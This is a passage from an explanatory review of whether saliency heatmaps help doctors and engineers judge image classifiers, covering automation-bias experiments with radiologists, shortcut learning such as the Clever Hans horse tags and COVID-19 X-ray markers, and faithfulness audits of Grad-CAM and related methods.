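| All 100 cases | 80 | 80 |

With the heatmap, doctors accept more of the correct advice but catch only half as many of the AI's errors. Overall accuracy alone would show no effect. If researchers compared doctors who had both the advice and the heatmap with doctors who had neither, they would attribute any effect of the advice to the heatmap.

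Wrong advice strongly affects radiologists even without a heatmap. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

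### A large benefit in mammography

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), tested whether heatmaps can weaken this effect. The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope describes the design in *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without help, with an AI's advice, and with the advice plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers shifted 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. The radiologists sometimes saw the advice before making a decision, and sometimes only after a first reading of their own.

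| Response to altered advice | Advice alone | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it when it came first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct first reading to match it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The least experienced radiologists benefited most from heatmaps. They followed 41.7 percent of the altered advice when it first came without heatmaps and 20.0 percent when it came with them. The most experienced followed 30.0 percent at first, without heatmaps, and still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases with them.

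This is the most encouraging result for heatmaps in medicine, but the order of the sessions makes it hard to interpret. The heatmaps came in the last session, when the radiologists had already seen every mammogram twice and may have become warier of the AI, which had given them bad advice in nearly a third of cases. A month's break helps people forget individual images, but not necessarily their opinion of the AI. If half of the radiologists had used the heatmaps in the second session and the plain advice in the third, the researchers could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of the earlier sessions.

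Such wariness may develop quickly. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave 94 radiographers and radiography students three X-ray examinations each from a set of 21. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21. Participants trusted the AI less at the end than at the beginning.

The size of the benefit in the mammography experiment is also uncertain. In the raw counts, the odds of following altered advice that came first fell from 65:115 to 32:148, an odds ratio of 0.38. The team's adjusted statistical model gives a ratio of 0.56, which would mean a fall from the starting rate of 36.1 percent to about 24 percent instead of 17.8. The same six radiologists made all 180 decisions in each cell of the table, with only two at each level of experience, so another six might respond quite differently.

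The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps more useful. They changed recommendations by hand, which doesn't change what the network computed. If the heatmap still came from the original computation, it may have fitted the altered advice poorly, and a radiologist could have noticed the mismatch. When a network makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same mistaken computation and may fit the wrong answer well.

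AuntMinnieEurope also reports that accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2 percent without help to 90.1 percent with advice and heatmaps. This comparison leaves out the session with advice alone, so it doesn't show what the heatmaps contributed. The researchers don't treat their rates of biased decisions as estimates for everyday screening, because half of the mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be.

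In an earlier experiment, described in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians advice on eight chest X-rays, with or without marks showing where to see the condition. Doctors in internal and emergency medicine read the X-rays significantly better with the marks, while radiologists improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment couldn't have detected any harm from marks that support bad advice.

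Rainey and colleagues included some wrong AI advice, and they showed the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis, so participants first responded to the heatmap alone. Participants were more accurate after the AI's feedback, except when the AI was wrong. Students also didn't improve on X-rays that showed an injury or disease. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same X-ray again.

### Experiments without a clear benefit

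Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 2026). In one of the few studies they rated at low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans under three conditions.

| Help | Correct grades |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| AI prediction | 87.7% |
| AI prediction and SmoothGrad heatmap | 88.5% |

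The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but adding the heatmap brought no further significant improvement. If every surgeon graded every scan, the heatmap added about seven correct answers out of 875. The explanations led surgeons to change some decisions, but 31 percent of those changes were wrong. Here too the heatmaps came last, so any effect of practice probably made them look more helpful.

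Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, used a design closer to that of Pesapane's team. They asked 92 radiologists to rate each breast in 15 mammograms, for a total of 2,760 decisions. Of the 30 suggestions available to each radiologist, 8 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating 78 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 28 percent when it was wrong. Errors did not differ significantly between radiologists who could see only the suggestions, those who could also open a heatmap, and those who could open both a heatmap and a bar chart of attributes such as the lesion's shape and density.

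The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83 percent of the cases where they could, most often before looking at the AI's suggestion. But they looked at the bar charts for more than two seconds in only 9 percent of cases.

Ud Din and colleagues cite this as the largest experiment of its kind that they found, with 92 radiologists split among seven groups. But only three of those groups were used to compare explanations, with about 13 radiologists each if the groups were equal in size. The other four belonged to a second experiment about attitudes towards AI, in which everyone had the heatmap. A comparison that small could miss a substantial benefit. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, marking the area most likely to look diseased, so the experiment tested how doctors respond to a plausible picture rather than to a heatmap computed from a classifier.

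Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. The Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal *Radiology*, gives the results in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was correct three quarters of the time. The AI either drew a box around the suspicious area or showed similar images from earlier patients. (The researchers call the boxes "local" and the similar images "global" explanations, although both concern a single diagnosis.)

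| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the X-ray | Similar earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference when the AI was wrong was not significant. Taking the figures at face value, the box raised accuracy by 5 points overall when the AI was right 75 percent of the time:

0.75 × 7.5 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 5.0

On these figures, the box would be the better choice for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. But it also made physicians agree with the AI faster, even when the AI was wrong, which the researchers call "reliance without verification". All the physicians got an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better than advice alone. The low accuracy with wrong advice is also hard to attribute to the explanations, because physicians may fail just as often when wrong advice comes without one.

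When the AI's advice was correct, doctors who were not experts in reading X-rays did better with the box only if the AI appeared confident, while experts did better with it only if the AI appeared unsure. The boxes were more precise when the AI was confident, which may have helped the non-experts find what they were looking for, while experts probably needed less help with the clear cases.

More detail can also make doctors less accurate. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied how different levels of explanation affect breast cancer diagnosis. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the 28 clinicians were less accurate when the system showed both its confidence and the tumour's location than when it gave the simplest version of its advice. The clinicians also found the more detailed versions harder to understand, but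 their trust did not change.

Explanations might be most valuable when a model is systematically biased, because a doctor could then see it relying on something irrelevant. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. Clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with help from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), lists the experiment among those in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance and explanations had no effect on it. So a picture that could expose a model's bias doesn't necessarily lead doctors to reject the model's advice.

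### When an explanation suits the wrong answer

The same explanation can help in one case and do harm in the next. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four kinds of help: the AI's advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. Each participant saw the four conditions in random order, which avoids the main weakness of the Pesapane experiment. The AI was right in 70 percent of cases.

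Written explanations caused significant overreliance. A network trained on radiologists' reports wrote each explanation to fit the diagnosis it had predicted, so even a wrong diagnosis could come with a sentence that sounded like a radiologist's. Adding a heatmap to the text reduced the overreliance, and the combination was the most useful of the four kinds of help. A heatmap can thus reduce doctors' overreliance on advice that comes with persuasive text, but that is a different benefit from improving on advice without any explanation.

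Three experienced radiologists also rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues combined these ratings with whether the AI's advice was right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mostly correct | Convincing: helps | Misleading: harms |
| Explanation mostly incorrect | Confusing: harms | Revealing: helps |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but its explanations had high ratings, and participants tended to agree with it. In another, it wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and poor explanations helped participants notice the error. When the AI correctly found that a patient had inhaled food or fluid, poor explanations made participants less accurate than they were with no explanations.

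To help doctors on the whole, an explanation must tend to look convincing when the AI is right and unconvincing when the AI is wrong. Neither plausibility nor faithfulness guarantees this. A heatmap that marked the lungs on every chest X-ray would always look plausible, so it would convince doctors of right and wrong diagnoses alike. If the network mistook scar tissue for pneumonia, a perfectly faithful heatmap would mark the scar and seem to support the diagnosis.

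Doctors may not use explanations to look for errors. Ud Din and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### What the reviews count

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, 37 of which used attribution methods, mostly heatmaps. The table shows the results for all kinds of explanation, counting only studies that measured the outcome directly.

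| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understand the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Clinicians trust the AI | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnoses and decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions are weaker evidence for explanations than they look, because they mix studies in which explanations helped with studies in which AI advice helped and happened to come with an explanation. For example, Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeon trial's rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent as positive, although nearly all of it came from the AI's prediction. Elsewhere in the review, they correctly say that the heatmaps brought no significant improvement.

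The small number of safety studies is a bigger gap. In one of the two positive studies, doctors saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, and in the other they saw similar cases, so neither relied on an ordinary heatmap. One of the negative results is also weaker than it looks. Ten clinicians followed the AI 86 percent of the time, whatever kind of explanation they saw. That is worrying, but the study had no comparison group that saw no explanation, so it doesn't show that the explanations were the cause.

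Most of the studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 percent of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Many only asked clinicians for their opinions, which are a poor guide to performance. In one study, 27 eye doctors often understood AI outputs less well than they thought.

Researchers still publish studies based on opinions. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026), experts reported more trust in 86.7 percent of evaluations after seeing Grad-CAM heatmaps. But doctors' trust may depend only slightly on whether they share the AI's reasons. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), when dermatologists and an AI had reached the same diagnosis, the correlation between the dermatologists' trust and the overlap of their reasons with the AI's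 was only 0.087.

Ud Din and colleagues consider examples and medical concepts more promising than heatmaps. Two studies of prostate scans support this view. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, mainly because the colours fell in the wrong places. In the other, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with explanations based on concepts. In the largest study in favour of examples, 118 participants understood and trusted counterfactual images more than heatmaps from LIME or LRP. Counterfactual images show how an image would have to change to get a different prediction. These participants were not medical experts, so the study is weak evidence about doctors.

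Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, 5 found an improvement, 6 found no effect and 2 found harm. These results are less favorable than the other review's, and probably more reliable, because small studies are more likely to produce large effects by chance. However, the reviewers counted anything meant to explain or clarify an AI's decision, not just heatmaps, and not all of the studies involved images.

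Jackson and colleagues also count three studies in which explanations made wrong advice more persuasive than the same advice without an explanation. One of these, the chest X-ray experiment described by RSNA, doesn't show this, because it had no group without explanations and its two kinds of explanation led to similar accuracy when the AI was wrong. They also found two studies in which explanations lowered clinicians' trust in wrong advice. They recommend that researchers stop trying to increase trust in general and test whether clinicians accept advice only when it deserves trust.

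### Why the results differ

The experiments that seem to contradict one another often tested different things.

| Experiment | Doctors | Source of the explanation | Source of the errors | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 | Grad-CAM | Researchers altered the advice | Advice alone, in an earlier session |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 92, in seven groups | Drawn by a radiologist | Researchers invented the advice | Advice alone, in another group |
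| RSNA | 220 | Boxes from a simulated AI | Simulated AI | Similar earlier cases |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 | Grad-CAM, text or both | The network's own mistakes | Advice alone, in random order |

The two mammography experiments are the most alike. In both, about 30 percent of the advice was wrong, usually by one category, but only Pesapane and colleagues found that heatmaps helped. The fixed order of sessions may have exaggerated the benefit they found, and the small groups of Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues may have hidden one. The hand-drawn heatmaps may also have made wrong suggestions look reasonable, whereas computed heatmaps could fail to match the altered advice. Differences in skill are an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists in the larger experiment mostly read few mammograms, and in the smaller one the least experienced gained most.

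The type of error also matters. A doctor can inspect the spot marked in a false alarm and reject it, but when an AI misses a cancer, there may be no mark to inspect, and its absence can mislead. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed the cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39 percent, compared with 71 percent without AI. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less closely at these images.

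Only readers who know the images well can easily reject false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans with and without the AI's marks. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called 23.3 percent of the scans unremarkable, down from 63.3 percent without the marks. Very experienced readers called 63.3 percent unremarkable with or without the marks. Because the marks were themselves the AI's advice, this experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a mark from the effect of being told there is an aneurysm.

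An AI can find the right spot in an image and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used several kinds of explanation for an AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One kind let them check whether the AI had found the right lesions, but not whether its conclusion was right. Heatmaps may therefore seem more useful in an experiment where the AI mostly marks the wrong spot than in one where it marks the right spot but grades it wrongly.

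Having radiologists read the image before they see the AI's advice may not solve the problem. Pesapane and colleagues recommend this order, with radiologists writing down their first impression, but it made little difference in their own experiment when no heatmaps were shown. Radiologists changed a correct first reading in 33.9 percent of the altered cases, and followed altered advice that came first in 36.1 percent. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice before making their own assessment.

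Doctors may also behave differently in a busy hospital than in an experiment. A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes a trial in which 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays of patients who might have COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. In another trial, at three centres, real-time explanations accompanied a significant improvement in grading narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound. The review reports no comparison with the same AI without explanations for either trial, so these results don't show what the explanations added.

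## Cases in which heatmaps exposed or hid a shortcut

Developers can check heatmaps for shortcuts before a classifier reaches doctors. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several from medical imaging, including surgical marks on the skin, chest drains and the make of an MRI scanner. A chest drain is a treatment, so a network that relies on it mostly recognises patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Researchers call this reliance on shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was reading its questioners' faces.

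### Horses recognised by a tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that sort photographs into 20 categories, such as "horse", "car" and "train". One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that uses a statistical summary of the small patterns in an image. Both were very accurate on test photographs from the same collection.

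The team drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. For one horse photograph, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. The researchers concluded that the older classifier recognised horses by the tag, which nobody had noticed was typical of horse pictures. When they searched the collection of 9,963 photographs, they found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

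They then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which greatly weakened the older classifier's answer but hardly affected the deep network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits established that the older classifier relied on the tag. The heatmap alone could not have established this, because heatmaps can highlight a tag even when the network doesn't use it, as Adebayo and colleagues showed in experiments with planted shortcuts.

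The deep network had a shortcut too, although its horse maps looked sensible. It accepted only square images, so software had filled in the borders of the others. In aeroplane photographs the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing this. They found it only with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which works as follows:

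1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a category.
2. Let a program group similar heatmaps.
3. Have a person look at the groups instead of at every map.

For horses, this gave four groups: horse and rider, tags on upright photographs, tags on wide ones, and surroundings such as wooden hurdles. For aeroplanes, one group of heatmaps highlighted the image borders. The researchers confirmed this shortcut by filling in the borders differently, which strongly changed the network's output. The heatmaps already contained this information, but people missed it when they looked at them one by one.

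### Markers and borders on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label.

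The first sign of trouble came when DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from Spain and predictive performance fell by half. The heatmaps then suggested why. Some highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows that authors had added for publication, and the edges of the image. The team concluded that the networks relied largely on differences between the collections of X-rays.

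To check this, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where shoulders usually appear in positive ones. For comparison, they made each change 1,000 times with random patches of the same size. The table shows their results, converted from logarithms into odds.

| Change | Odds of COVID-19 according to the network | Random patches with a larger effect |
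|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

These effects are very large, though each comes from a single X-ray. The team also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks altered the lungs, as the disease does, but they also altered markers and borders, so a classifier could have learned either kind of difference.

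DeGrave and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Their claim that such methods are guaranteed to give importance to important pixels is too strong, because integrated gradients can give zero to a feature that the output depends on, as in the example of x − x². A highlighted marker was a good reason to test markers, but an area without colour could still have mattered.

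Testing at another hospital isn't enough either, because some shortcuts work there too. The researchers found the same difference in patient positioning in the Spanish data. They estimate that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. The estimate assumes that shortcuts caused the whole drop on the Spanish X-rays, but the researchers ruled out some other explanations. The drop remained when they used simpler networks, and when they counted only patients whose X-rays had shown a radiologist signs of COVID-19.

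Other cues have no location for a heatmap to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that can detect only one kind of cue, such as sharpness. If such a network can tell positive from negative X-rays, the cue is available as a shortcut. In COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, both sharpness and contrast predicted the label. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither problem. A heatmap of a network that relied on sharpness might highlight the ribs or the lungs, and a viewer would have no reason to suspect the camera settings. A viewer would also have no reason to suspect that a network relied on a patient's age, sex or race, which networks can detect from medical images through signs that people can't see.

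### Plausible maps of wrong answers

*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, by Bassi and Attux, describes a classifier in which one network outlined the lungs and a second made the diagnosis. The heatmaps were reassuring, highlighting areas that radiologists also considered potentially important for COVID-19. Yet the team's own experiments still pointed to bias from the databases. If the second network receives little besides the lungs as input, its heatmap has to fall on the lungs, whatever it has learned.

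Hospital staff increasingly inspect heatmaps before they approve a system. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined such heatmaps for three networks built to detect diseases and other abnormalities. The X-rays came from VinDr-CXR, a public collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of finding. The team computed 1,528 heatmaps with integrated gradients and compared them with boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed.

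When a network named the wrong disease, as judged by radiologists' labels, its map still tended to highlight abnormal tissue. The attribution on these areas exceeded the level expected by chance by 9.8 percent (p = 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶). A reviewer who saw diseased tissue highlighted could easily conclude that the diagnosis was right. The networks also missed diseases in places that their maps highlighted. This was true of 51.4 percent of the misses by one network, a Swin transformer, including every enlarged heart that it missed.

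The tiny p-value means the effect is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is. Zain and colleagues also measured the maps rather than reviewers' decisions, so the study shows how a reviewer could be misled but not how often it happens. The maps may even have been faithful, since a network can respond to a real shadow on the lung and mislabel it. There is more reason to doubt the maps from DenseNet-121, one of the three networks. When the team randomized its weights, its maps still had a correlation of 0.51 with the originals, which the team counted as a narrow failure of the test.

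The maps weren't convincing for correct diagnoses either. The share of attribution inside the radiologists' boxes was at most 0.153 for every network. The results cover only one collection, and the team's method of selecting maps excluded three important findings, including collapsed lungs.

### What an expert's outline can't show

In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists' judgement for ten conditions on chest X-rays. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that all seven heatmap methods were worse than radiologists at locating the conditions. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Grad-CAM did best. One of the researchers told Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, that heatmaps were not yet reliable enough to validate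 individual clinical decisions.

That warning is sensible for a doctor who uses a heatmap to find the disease. But it doesn't follow that the heatmaps misrepresented the networks. Overlap with an outline is usually the area that lies in both the map and the outline, divided by the area that lies in either. The network doesn't appear in this calculation. Suppose a network is meant to detect collapsed lungs, and some of the patients have a chest drain:

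| What the network uses | What the map marks | Overlap with the radiologist's outline | Is the map faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collapsed lung | The collapsed lung | High | Yes |
| The collapsed lung | The edge of the heart | Low | No |
| The drain | The drain | Low | Yes |
| The drain | The collapsed lung | High | No |

In the second row, a poor map makes a good network look bad. In the third, the map exposes a dangerous network, but the heatmap method would score poorly because the map doesn't match the outline. The last row is the worst case because the map scores well while hiding the shortcut. Overlap with the outline therefore measures a map's plausibility. To find out which row applies, someone has to remove the drain from the image and run the network again.

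Overlap can also be low when both the network and the map are good. If a radiologist outlines 1,000 pixels and the network needs only 200 of them, a perfect map of those 200 has an overlap of 0.2.

*XBench* (2025) suggests that the networks cause part of the problem. It compared seven vision-language models on 12,601 chest X-ray cases. Models trained on chest X-rays located large, clearly bounded abnormalities better than models trained on ordinary photographs, but all of them had trouble with small or diffuse ones. Since the overlap depends on the model tested, a low score can't be blamed on the heatmap method alone.

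People may trust the look of a map even when a test contradicts it. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024), researchers kept only the most highlighted parts of chest X-rays and measured how well the network's score held up. Random masks reached 0.683, higher than Grad-CAM (0.594) and Score-CAM (0.491). The researchers had found the maps from these two methods more focused and explainable than most, and they concluded that the measure should be used with caution. A map's tidy appearance is not evidence that the measure is flawed, though it may well be, because the choice of what replaces the removed pixels can change such scores.

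### Melanoma maps that dermatologists liked

Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues asked whether a melanoma classifier's heatmaps match the signs dermatologists look for (*Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, 2023). Two dermatologists graded 100 melanomas for asymmetry, irregular borders and uneven colour, and then graded the heatmaps. They graded asymmetry and borders from 0 to 2. Equal grades for the lesion and the map counted as full agreement, and a difference of 1 counted as partial agreement. For colour, they judged directly how well the map matched the lesion.

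| Method | Full agreement | Full or partial agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.0% | 93.6% |
| LIME | 35.6% | 89.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 36.6% | 88.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 32.0% | 86.4% |
| Score-CAM | 30.2% | 84.6% |

The researchers concluded that the maps, especially Grad-CAM's, agreed significantly with clinical features, and called the results trustworthy. The figures in the last column are much less impressive than they look. If someone picked both grades at random, the grades would differ by 2 in only two of the nine possible combinations, so 78 percent of cases would count as full or partial agreement. Maps that always got a 1 would show at least partial agreement for every lesion.

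Some of the agreement also had nothing to do with the classifier's reasons. LIME had the highest rate of full agreement on asymmetry, at 57.5 percent. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues explain that LIME divides a lesion into patches of different colours, so its maps are almost never symmetrical, and melanomas usually aren't either. Eigen-CAM often drew a rectangle over the whole lesion, so it necessarily included the areas with abnormal colour. As with the COVID-19 classifier, a separate network had first removed most of the background, so the heatmap's colours could hardly fall anywhere except on the lesion.

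The study included no independent check, such as smoothing a lesion's border and running the classifier again. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't establish whether the classifier used the same features as the dermatologists. All 100 images were melanomas that the classifier had recognised correctly. In earlier tests it had wrongly flagged about a fifth of the lesions that weren't melanomas. If the heatmaps for those false alarms looked just as convincing, a dermatologist couldn't use heatmaps to tell whether the classifier was right.

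### An audit of factory inspection

In chip factories, classifiers sort silicon wafers by defect pattern, and engineers use heatmaps to check that the classifier responds to the defect. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) examines four networks trained on 172,950 wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a wafer are faulty. It uses Grad-CAM for three of the networks and attention rollout for the fourth, a vision transformer called ViT-Tiny. Attention rollout combines the weights that determine how much each patch of the image draws on the others.

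When Jia and colleagues removed the wafer images from beneath the Grad-CAM maps, the maps of one network, ResNet18, showed nearly the same red blob in the upper left for all nine classes. With the wafers underneath, the maps had looked smooth, and they had seemed to vary with the type of defect because the wafers showed through. An engineer who saw only those overlays would probably have concluded that the networks were using the defects.

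The deletion test confirmed the problem. For ResNet18, removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave a score of 0.49, and removing them in random order gave 0.50 (lower is better). The table shows the results for all four networks. In the first two columns, the testers set removed pixels to zero, the background value. In the last column, they blurred the pixels instead.

| Network and method | Its own method | RISE | Its own method, blurred |
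|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

All four networks scored well with RISE, so their answers did depend on a small set of pixels, which Grad-CAM had failed to identify. (RISE has an advantage here because its random masks also set pixels to zero.) The unfaithful Grad-CAM maps had made the two most accurate networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, look worse than they were.

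Jia and colleagues argue that a heatmap is more faithful when it is computed from quantities the network uses to pass on information. Their best evidence is that Grad-CAM did no better than a random order on ViT-Tiny either, scoring 0.49, while attention rollout scored 0.22 on the same network. The small images may also have put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, because the last layer of Swin-Tiny divides the wafer into only four cells, so Grad-CAM can at best show which quarter matters.

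But ViT-Tiny's lead disappeared when the testers blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero. Blurring may leave enough of a defect visible for the network to recognise it, so setting pixels to zero is arguably the better test for wafers. The order changed again on photographs of industrial products, where attention rollout had the worst deletion score of the four (0.77) and Grad-CAM on ResNet18 had the best (0.41). Yet attention rollout overlapped most with the real defects (0.24, compared with 0.13 for ResNet18), so an engineer choosing by overlap would have picked the least faithful map by the deletion test.

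Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues found similar changes in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, which tested 11 methods on three networks and 11 image collections. On a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank over six measures was 2.67 for ordinary photographs but 7.78 for CT scans. SmoothGrad ranked first for eye scans on the same network but last overall on a vision transformer. A hospital therefore can't rely on a method just because it did well on photographs or on a different network.

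### What published cases leave out

These cases show that heatmaps can expose a shortcut and can also mislead, but not how often either happens. Suppose 100 teams each have a network with a shortcut, and 10 of them spot it on a heatmap and publish. The other 90 see nothing unusual to report, and many never learn what they missed, so a reader of the journals finds only the ten successes. Striking failures are also easier to publish than inspections in which the heatmaps looked ordinary and the network was sound. So are false alarms, in which a heatmap highlights a tag but editing the image shows that the network ignores it.

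The aeroplane borders are an unusually informative case because Lapuschkin and colleagues reported both that they had missed the shortcut and how they later found it. A fairer estimate of how well heatmaps expose shortcuts would come from showing heatmaps of networks with known shortcuts to people who don't know what to look for. Heatmaps did poorly in the experiments of that kind.

Even so, there is a good argument for keeping heatmaps as a source of ideas to test. An engineer could edit thousands of details in a photograph, and few engineers would think to start with a line of text in the corner. A heatmap can help them choose even if it isn't very faithful. Suppose 1 in 100 details is a shortcut, but 1 in 10 of the details that heatmaps highlight is one. The engineer then needs about 10 tests to find a shortcut instead of 100. Checking a false lead takes only an edited image and another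 run of the network.

The argument is weaker when searching the heatmaps takes a lot of work. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have to look through large sets of medical heatmaps to find a shortcut, and describes newer methods that instead generate realistic altered X-rays from a text instruction. Grouping the heatmaps first, as SpRAy does, reduces the work. But the argument only covers maps that look suspicious. A plausible map gives an engineer nothing to test, so an engineer who has found nothing odd still needs to try the network on images from another source and on images with likely cues removed.
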